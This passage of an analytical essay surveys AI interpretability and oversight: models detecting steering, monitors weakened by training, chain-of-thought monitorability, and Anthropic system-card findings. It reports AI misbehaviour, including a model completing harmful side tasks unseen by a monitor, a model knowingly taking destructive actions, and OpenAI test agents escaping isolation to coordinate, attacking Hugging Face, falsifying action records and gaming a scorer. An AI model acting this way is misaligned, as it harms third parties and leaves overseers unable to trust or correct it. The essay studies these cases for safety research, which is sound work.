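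There is a reasonable case for sometimes training against a monitor. A monitor that developers never act on protects nobody, and training against one may be the quickest way to remove a fault that is already doing harm. The mild training in Baker and colleagues' experiment did some good. A developer might accept the risk if the monitor is hard to evade, the training pressure is light, and other monitors that use different signals are kept out of the training to check the result. But the developer can't then cite the first monitor's lack of alerts as proof that the training worked.

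In this respect, a monitor used in training resembles the oscilloscope connected to the evolved circuits. The oscilloscope gave accurate readings, but the circuits had come to depend on its presence.

### Whether a model can tell

People may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Copying a model's activations leaves every number it computes unchanged, so the model cannot detect the copying. It could still learn about the monitoring from its instructions or training data, but it would then behave the same whether or not the monitor was running. If an inspector alters the activations, the model's computation changes, and the model could detect that change.

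Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models notice when they are being steered. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something, did so before mentioning the word, named the right concept and remained coherent. The model had to report noticing something first because a model steered towards dust will soon start to write about dust, and could then infer the steering from its own text.

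Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The controls rule out several mundane explanations.

| What Lindsey did with Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Injected a concept at the best layer and strength | Noticed and named in about 20% of trials |
| Injected nothing | No false alarm in 100 trials |
| Injected concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions | No increase in "yes" answers |
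| Let the model talk about any concept if it detected none | 18% of 50 trials |
| Injected random patterns, which had to be stronger | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Asked only whether anything felt unusual | 2 of 50 trials suggested real detection |

By the 3/n rule, 100 trials without a false alarm still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which is well below 20%. The unrelated questions show that the injections did not just make the model more likely to say yes. The fourth test addresses the possibility that the model claimed a detection only so that it could talk about the word. In the last test, the model was not given an explanation of the procedure, and detection almost disappeared. This result is the most relevant to safety testing, because a developer who steers a model in a test is unlikely to explain the procedure to it first.

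Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, with failure still the norm. The experiment doesn't establish how the ability works, and the models may have invented much of what they wrote about their "experience". A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), uses a similar prompt that tells the model half of the trials are controls, and assesses separately whether the model noticed an injection and whether it named the right word.

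Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an intervention can distort a model's account of its own behavior. The researchers put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Anyone who steers a model and then asks why it did something should expect the steering to affect the explanation.

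Ferrara's tests of eight open-weight models, with up to 15 billion parameters, found no ability to detect changes to their own activations. While a model worked on an ordinary test question, Ferrara zeroed, rescaled, added noise to or replaced some of its activations, then asked whether anything in its computation had changed. The answers had to beat three kinds of control. The first was a sham run in which nothing had changed. The second was a random alteration that did a similar amount of damage, to check whether the model noticed the particular change or only that something was wrong. In the third, a second copy of the model saw only the visible text and had to guess.

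The models did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.07% over 11,216 pairs of trials. That figure is very precise, but it comes from only two of the eight models, and one of them gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. Ferrara also matched the damage properly for only one model, though this hardly matters when the answers could not beat even the sham runs.

A probe on the activations of the same two models could still detect whether Ferrara had altered them, with 95.8% accuracy for one and 75.0% for the other. The model that always gave the same answer was noticeably less confident in it after an alteration, and its confidence alone predicted alterations with 64.7% accuracy. After Ferrara trained a version of that model to report alterations, it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, although it had not seen those alterations in training.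 A model that cannot report a change can therefore learn to do so quickly if training rewards it.

Ferrara and Lindsey don't contradict each other. The models that did best in Lindsey's tests were larger commercial ones, and a pattern that stands for a concept may be easier to recognise than noise or a missing component. Ferrara also cites work suggesting that some apparent introspection is only a tendency to say yes after an intervention, and that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a strange input. A model might still notice that something is odd without knowing the cause, and that could be enough to affect a safety test.

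None of these experiments tested what a model does after it notices steering. A developer would want to know whether a model that detects steering in a safety test behaves better than it otherwise would. The most capable models in Lindsey's study were the best at noticing, so the answer may change as models improve.

| What the inspector does | Does it disturb the system? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
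| Copies activations | False for a network on digital chips, apart from rounding. True for some evolved circuits, and possible where agents run side by side and a delay changes the order of events | The hardware, and whether timing matters |
| Ablates, steers or substitutes a reconstruction | True, by design. Unintended effects range from undetectable to garbled output | The strength, and whether it happens on a copy or on the released system |
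| Trains the model on what a monitor reads | True under strong training, which can leave the behaviour in place and make the monitor blind to it. Light training has sometimes helped | The pressure applied, and whether other monitors stay out of training |
| Alters a system that may notice | True in about a fifth of trials for the best Claude models when told what to look for, and false for the open-weight models tested. Untested whether noticing changes how a model behaves in a safety test | The model, the kind of alteration and the prompt |

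## What readability costs, and whether it helps people supervise

Developers can choose a kind of system that people can read from the start, instead of trying to interpret whatever representations training produces. Many engineers have assumed that such a system will be less accurate. David Gunning of DARPA, the US military's research agency, charted this assumption around 2016. His chart, reproduced in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, ranks deep networks as the most accurate method and the hardest to understand, with decision trees near the opposite end.

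Some customers will accept lower accuracy. Dmitry Malioutov of IBM built a neural network for a large insurance company and offered it a less accurate set of rules as an alternative. According to Nautilus, the company took the rules because its staff could relate to them, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business.

### Where simple models do as well

The insurer may not always have to make that sacrifice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She points out that DARPA's chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She says that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, diagnoses or past convictions.

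Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. On records from Broward County, Florida, the following rules had similar error rates:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
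- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

They look like something a probation officer might have made up, but a program found them by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Three rules with an error of 33% would score 0.36, and ten rules with an error of 30% would score 0.40, so the program would choose the three rules. Short rules are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

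COMPAS is not a very good test of the supposed trade-off, however. Experts designed it, so it isn't a learned system, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. The three rules show that courts don't need a secret formula, but they don't show that a readable model can match the best opaque one. For evidence of that, she relies on other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted rearrest about equally well. The pneumonia records are also better evidence, since Caruana's readable curves were about as accurate on them as the opaque models.

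Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding errors in the data and correcting them. Comparing algorithms on fixed data doesn't measure that benefit.

All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns, such as "asthma", already mean something to people. An image network starts from pixels, which have no such meaning individually, so it has to construct its own concepts, and people struggle to read those. Rudin grants that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but she argues that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. She also proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever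 an equally accurate readable one exists. That ban could remove COMPAS from the courts, but nobody has a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or write a program, so it would hardly affect chatbots.

### Building a network around named concepts

One way to make a larger network readable is a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that scores concepts people have named and passes those scores on to the output. The largest language models of this kind are still small by current standards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was trained by the company Guide Labs. To get labels, its developers first built a program that assigned more than 33,000 concepts to passages in over a trillion tokens of text.

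Even 33,000 concepts can't cover everything in the text. The model therefore also has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which it learns for itself, and a residual for whatever neither group captures. It scores each possible next word by adding up three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Suppose named concepts contribute 3 to a word's score, unnamed concepts contribute 2, and the remainder contributes 1. Concepts then account for 83% of the score, but named concepts account for only half. In the real model, concepts accounted for 87.6% on average. That figure includes unnamed concepts, which somebody still has to interpret, so the share people can already read is smaller.

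The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Its share is much larger in small models, because the list of concepts doesn't shrink with the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, a 2026 paper on interpretable design, reports 4.21 million parameters for a toy language model and 6.07 million, or 44% more, for a version built like Steerling.

It is harder to measure how much readability reduces performance. On average, Steerling came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. But those models also differed in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. But they acknowledge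 that the long list of concepts holds back the smallest models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it probably is. The full model also did slightly worse than their better forecast, roughly as if it had given the correct piece of text 10% less probability.

They considered removing the residual to force every prediction through the concepts, but kept it because the loss of capability was too large. Some trade-off therefore remains, even if it is much smaller than DARPA's chart suggests.

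Naming a concept also doesn't guarantee that an operator can use it to correct the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling 400 patient messages and checked whether it recognised the ones that needed urgent attention. It missed 85 of the 132 emergencies that a doctor had written for the test. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of emergency. Their best setting, which surprisingly turned the emergency concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 emergencies the model had caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. Madsen and colleagues' method, which also steers the model's earlier layers, might have worked better.

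Basu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model, which caught 45% of the emergencies. A probe on its activations ranked an emergency above a harmless message 98.2% of the time. They interpret this as a large gap between the model's knowledge and its answers. But part of the gap may come from the choice of messages. Two thirds of the doctor's messages were emergencies, compared with 6% of the real ones, so a probe that only recognised who had written a message would have scored about 83% on the same measure. The best attempt to steer Qwen corrected 19 of its 79 misses and lost 4 of the 65 emergencies it had caught. This was a real improvement, but most of the errors remained.

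### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI has tried a more drastic approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept across many units, so each unit tends to represent something simple.

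In Python, for example, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One unit in the model responds to both kinds of mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the text ends, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value there, which determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

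The researchers also predicted a failure by studying another circuit, which decides whether a list should close with one bracket or two. The model marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the text so far, and uses two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Over ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model uses only one closing bracket. The real model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit gave the researchers a reason to test long lists, though a tester might have found the failure by trying them anyway.

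Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. Better software could reduce that, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model readable. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

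A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and more readable, so there is some room to improve the trade-off. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models as readable counterparts to an ordinary model, with a way to translate activations between them. In two small tests, they changed a unit in the sparse model, translated the change to the ordinary model, and shifted its output in the expected direction. If this worked at scale, a developer could keep the efficient model and train a readable counterpart only for the tasks where it mattered, perhaps a narrow set involving deception.

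### Some ordinary networks are easier to read than others

Readability also varies among networks that nobody designed to be readable. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict a language model's mistakes from activations in its middle layers. Much of the probes' signal came from the model's confidence, which an operator can get more simply from the output. Controlling for confidence removed 60% of the signal on average across 14 models.

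Carmichael then compared the remaining correlation between the probe's score and the model's errors across Pythia, a family of models that share a training recipe but differ in shape. The correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six configurations, but only about 0.10 in three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, too low to distinguish reliably from zero. One of those three models was 3.5 times the size of another, so size doesn't explain the difference. A model of this shape also showed the higher correlation early in training, but lost it while its predictions kept improving.

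Encouragingly, a developer may be able to get a more readable model just by choosing a different shape. But the shapes that lost the signal varied between families of models, so developers would have to check their own models. The finding also comes from one independent researcher studying one narrow signal, and there is no reason yet to assume that deception or a hidden objective would follow the same pattern.

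### What it costs to keep reasoning in words

A model that works through a problem in text gives overseers something to read without any special architecture. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this text may be informative. First, models need it for hard tasks. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, results pass from earlier layers to later ones and can't go back while the model is working on the same token. A model with 50 layers can therefore do only about 50 steps in a row. To continue, it has to write something down and read it back, so a long plan must pass through the text. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though this tendency could change.

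Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, a monitor may not understand it. Korbak and colleagues grant that the written steps might look innocent while the incriminating ones stay in the activations, and that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. But a monitor can also succeed without any explanation of the mechanism. In a case study in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues gave models hints from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, though seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change.

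Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used the term *monitorability tax* for what a developer gives up to keep the chain of thought informative. In their cheating experiments, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. To keep that advantage, a developer has to avoid penalising suspicious reasoning in training, even where penalising it might improve the model.

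Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also take more computing time. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing long reasoning could make a model skip steps that matter to a monitor. If such a penalty would cut the average chain of thought from 10,000 tokens to 4,000 without making the answers worse, a developer who decides against it must generate 2.5 times as much reasoning per answer, on average. Korbak and colleagues also suggest that, if the reasoning becomes less informative during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. That version would lack whatever the model had learned since.

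The largest sacrifice for readability may be giving up *latent reasoning*, in which a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of turning them into words. Latent reasoning could make models more efficient and capable, but a monitor would have no text to read. Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile partly for this reason. Developers can also lose monitorability by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, such as the chain of thought leaking into the material used for grading.

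Competition makes the tax harder to sustain. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that each developer may hesitate to accept it without assurance that its rivals will too. They note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. They want developers to publish a few standard measurements, including how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the actions alone. Everyone could then at least see what benefit the tax brings. Korbak and colleagues don't think developers should always accept the tax, since training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model much safer with only a small loss of monitorability.

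### People who see an explanation

Giving something up for readability makes sense only if it helps someone make better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in experiments where 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models all made the same predictions, but some used two features and others eight. Some participants could see how the model weighed the features, while others saw only the features and the predicted price.

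People who saw the workings of a two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. A model that adds a fixed amount for every bathroom will price it far too high. Showing people the model's formula did not help them notice this mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded people, leaving them less attention for the apartment's odd layout. This result is a particular problem for anyone relying on transparency for safety, because human supervisors most need to catch large, unusual mistakes.

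Rudin distinguishes a readable model from an opaque one with a separate explanation, which can be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases. Poor explanations might therefore account for some disappointing experiments, but not this one, because participants saw the actual formula.

Two meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, suggest that explanations generally do little to help users. Max Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant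 difference.

If a study reports only how many correct decisions people make overall, readers can miss that explanations made people worse at catching an AI's errors. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a person accepts 72 of the right answers and catches 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 80 correct decisions. With explanations, the person trusts the AI more, accepting 76 of the right answers but catching only 3 of the wrong ones, for a total of 79. The total hardly changes, but the person now misses 17 errors instead of 12.

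### Engineers are in a different position

Most of these experiments tested users who saw one case at a time, had perhaps a minute to decide, and could only accept or reject the advice. An engineer debugging a system can spend weeks on a single fault, choose which inputs to try, alter the network and test the repair. One discovery can then improve every later decision, so Pomerleau needed to find the grass habit only once, as did Caruana's team with the asthma rule. Studies of users don't measure these benefits, so they can't show that engineers would manage equally well without seeing inside a system.

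Two studies from 2020 give reason to doubt engineers who merely say that a tool helps them. *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, found that many data scientists trusted two common interpretability tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In a study of debugging, Julius Adebayo, a co-author of the Steerling paper, and other colleagues asked people to act as quality testers and decide whether an image classifier was fit to sell. The testers saw pictures highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the classifier, but they failed to identify the defective models from the highlighting and relied mainly on the classifier's answers.

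Those testers worked with highlighted images, which are much cruder than the circuits Gao and colleagues mapped. A fairer trial would give engineers the same faulty systems and the same time, but let only half of them examine the systems' internal states. Researchers would count how many faults each group found, how often it mistook harmless behaviour for a fault, and how many of its repairs still worked on new inputs. The 2025 auditing game came close to this design, but it was small and didn't isolate the value of access to internal states.

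## What released frontier models and their incidents show

The largest AI companies can already study their models' internals, which that trial would let only half its engineers do. They hold the parameters, activations and training records of their own models and employ people to study them full time. Their published findings are useful evidence, but each company chooses the tests, runs them on its own product and decides which results to publish. No company has released two versions of a model, one after studying its internals and one without, so nobody can measure how much the study contributed to safety.

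### What Anthropic reads before a release

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran on the model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was the first to include tests that used mechanistic interpretability. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, which made its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. So Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that accompanied this recognition, suppressed them by steering, and ran the tests again. The model behaved worse in some of these repeated tests.

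Anthropic (2026) did something similar for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Suppressing the recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on the other tests (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use, where requests look less like tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be hard to find out which is true. One way would be to run the model on real attempts at misuse with and without the suppression. If it refused fewer with the suppression, the checking also helps it refuse misuse in real use, and removing it in a test would make the model look worse than it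 is.

The steering made the model write less about being tested, but often had little effect on recognition it didn't put into words. The model may therefore still have recognised many of the tests, and the modest increase may understate the problem. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with these uncertainties unresolved.

By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic was also reading activations during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the system card, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the features that influenced an answer, they estimated how much the answer would change if each feature were slightly stronger. *Section 4b*, from the same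 notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled conversations from training and checked them for features linked to cheating, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

Labelled features inside a model let a developer search far more conversations than people could read. But a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might also respond to a detective story, so somebody still has to read what the search finds.

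In one set of tests, Mythos Preview had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 4 to 5% of the time under realistic conditions, and 13.8% of the time when it had a scratchpad hidden from the monitor, a condition meant to give an upper bound. A monitor's success evidently depends a good deal on what the model writes down and whether the monitor can read it.

Anthropic used the same methods for Opus 4.7 later that month, as a regular part of the assessment. These methods have not made evaluation awareness easy to measure. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. Anthropic left its assessment of the overall risk from misalignment at "very low", though higher than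 for models before Mythos Preview.

An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic still underestimated the model's evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that Anthropic was more confident than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

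The card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Better information may help a model that deletes a file because nothing in its activations marks the file as important, but it won't help one that deletes the file even though its activations mark the deletion as forbidden. The model's behavior can look identical in both cases, so the finding could keep a developer from trying the wrong repair.

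The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic could show what the model does with the representation. A model that reads "do not delete this file" will probably represent prohibition in some form, just as it represents files. Finding that representation doesn't show that it influenced the decision to delete.

So far these findings have had a more visible effect on how Anthropic describes its models than on what it does with them. Anthropic doesn't present any of these findings as its reason for releasing, delaying or restricting a model. The findings may have influenced training or internal discussions, but outsiders can't tell.

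### Words a model is ready to say

People have to work out what a sparse autoencoder's features mean before they can use them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, presented a method that gives its readings directly in words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens, or J-lens, improves on the logit lens, which does poorly in earlier layers because the network encodes information differently there. To correct for this difference, the researchers calculate how a small change in each layer's activations would alter the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, both at that point in the text and later. They then average the effects over a thousand texts.

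Suppose a layer has only two numbers. In three texts, raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "soccer" by 3, 1 and 2, an average of 2. Raising the second number by 1 changes the score by 5, −5 and 0, an average of 0. The lens for "soccer" is then (2, 0), and a layer with activations (3, 4) scores 2·3 + 0·4 = 6. The second number can have a large effect in a single text, but the lens gives it no weight because its average effect is zero. Scoring every word this way and taking the highest scores gives a short list of words that the model is disposed to output, even if it never outputs them.

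In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model copied the sentence, and its output showed no trace of the calculation. But partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed the results of the calculation's two steps, with "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

A reading of this kind might be only a by-product of what the model is doing, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the lens showed "soccer" strongly and "rugby" weakly, they exchanged the two strengths and left the rest of the activations alone. The model then answered "Rugby". They repeated this across fourteen categories, choosing replacements that had not been among the model's ten likeliest answers. The replacement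 reached the top five in 88% of trials. (This is a slightly easier target than getting the model to say it.)

They then tested whether any representation of the concept would have worked as well. They made a vector for each concept using Lindsey's method and split it into a combination of sixteen J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation. When they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the exchange, the J-lens part put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's 5% disappeared when they held the relevant J-lens strengths at their normal values.

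This is good evidence that a small part of the model's internal state governs what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which, in a theory from neuroscience, makes some information available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The J-lens could be useful to an auditor. In safety tests it showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that did not appear in the model's output. It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, though behaviour trained in deliberately may be unusually easy to read.

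An auditor could not safely treat the absence of such words as a clean result. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. It correctly continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. They also asked the model when the events took place, and this time "past" appeared. The model used the information both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name it.

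Harmful behaviour that works as automatically as grammar might never show up in the lens. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when the J-space was suppressed, but lost its more complex abilities. The basic method also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Even a perfect list of words wouldn't explain the algorithm that produced them.

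Still, this partial understanding led to a new way of training. If the model reasons silently with things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted might change how it reasons when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they had not trained directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement, which suggests that they helped cause it.

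Outsiders can check part of this. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article by an author outside Anthropic, reproduces a small example on an open model. But outsiders can repeat the experiments on Claude only if Anthropic gives them access.

### Probes in products

Some products already use simpler readings of activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic designed to stop people from getting dangerous help from Claude, for instance with chemical weapons. A probe on Claude's activations checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

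Using a probe to choose which exchanges the larger classifier checks saves a great deal of computation. Suppose the classifier needs a fifth as much computation as Claude. Running it on every exchange would add 20% to the computation, but if the probe passes on only one exchange in twenty, it adds 1%. The probe itself adds almost nothing. Anthropic reported that its system needed a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that checked every exchange in full.

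The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, few ordinary users would notice. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through, so Anthropic had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours, and it judged the protection to be strong. But the attackers' failures don't establish how often dangerous requests get through, and new attackers may find something they missed.

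Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the development of these probes, using requests for help with cyberattacks as the test case. Probes that worked on short texts often failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its score over all the tokens. If twenty tokens in a dangerous passage each score 1 and the rest of the text scores 0, the average is 0.2 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.002 in a text of 10,000. Probes that respond to the highest scores instead avoid this dilution. Kramár and colleagues still needed varied training examples to handle other changes in the input, and they got the best accuracy for the money by combining probes with a language model that checked the harder cases.

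Neither company had to explain how its model represents a dangerous request. But people can write or collect plenty of examples of such requests, which they can't do for hidden objectives, so the success of these probes is weak evidence that a probe would find a hidden objective.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

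The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, could remove confidential information from the report, and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. METR stated that it had noted in the report any removal important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

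OpenAI published its own technical report. Together the two accounts draw on several kinds of evidence:

| Question | Main evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents took part? | More than 70,000 messages and files, matched to about 1,300 transcripts | Some activity is missing, and about 7% of transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified |
| What were they trying to do? | The reasoning in the transcripts | METR and OpenAI describe the motive differently |
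| Why did the models tend to act this way? | OpenAI's review of reasoning from training, and its records of which tasks models could solve | OpenAI did this review itself, with hindsight |
| What revealed the problem? | Security alerts and Hugging Face's own investigation | The alerts that led to containment came after the attack |

This table contains no activations. The investigators could establish who did what from the messages and transcripts. METR looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and from this estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

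It was harder to establish why the agents falsified records, and investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to do it. Many agents had impossible tasks and tried to trick the automated scorer into passing their answers. They acted on the assumption that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained improperly, but OpenAI wasn't running any such check. An investigator with only the action logs would have seen the falsified records and might reasonably have concluded that the agents were hiding their actions from people. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records was always about the scorer.

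METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. The difference matters for predicting what similar agents would attack next. Both accounts rest on the models' reasoning, but OpenAI's report quotes almost none of it, an omission that *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes, so readers can't easily tell which account is right.

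A weakness of METR's analysis is that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of it, because the transcripts were too long for three people to analyze. The agents made mistakes, and one described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. The same model had taken part in the incident, so METR couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

Activations might have helped to show whether the agents acted for the reasons they wrote down. But METR couldn't have obtained activations by replaying the transcripts, as Oldfield and colleagues did, because that requires running the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model, and even its own researchers couldn't use it. To get this kind of evidence after an incident, an investigator needs either saved activations or a secure way to run the model again.

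The agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but their reasoning was unusually frank. They made no apparent effort to disguise it, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought. If so, the company gained something valuable by accepting the "monitorability tax", the performance a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning monitorable.

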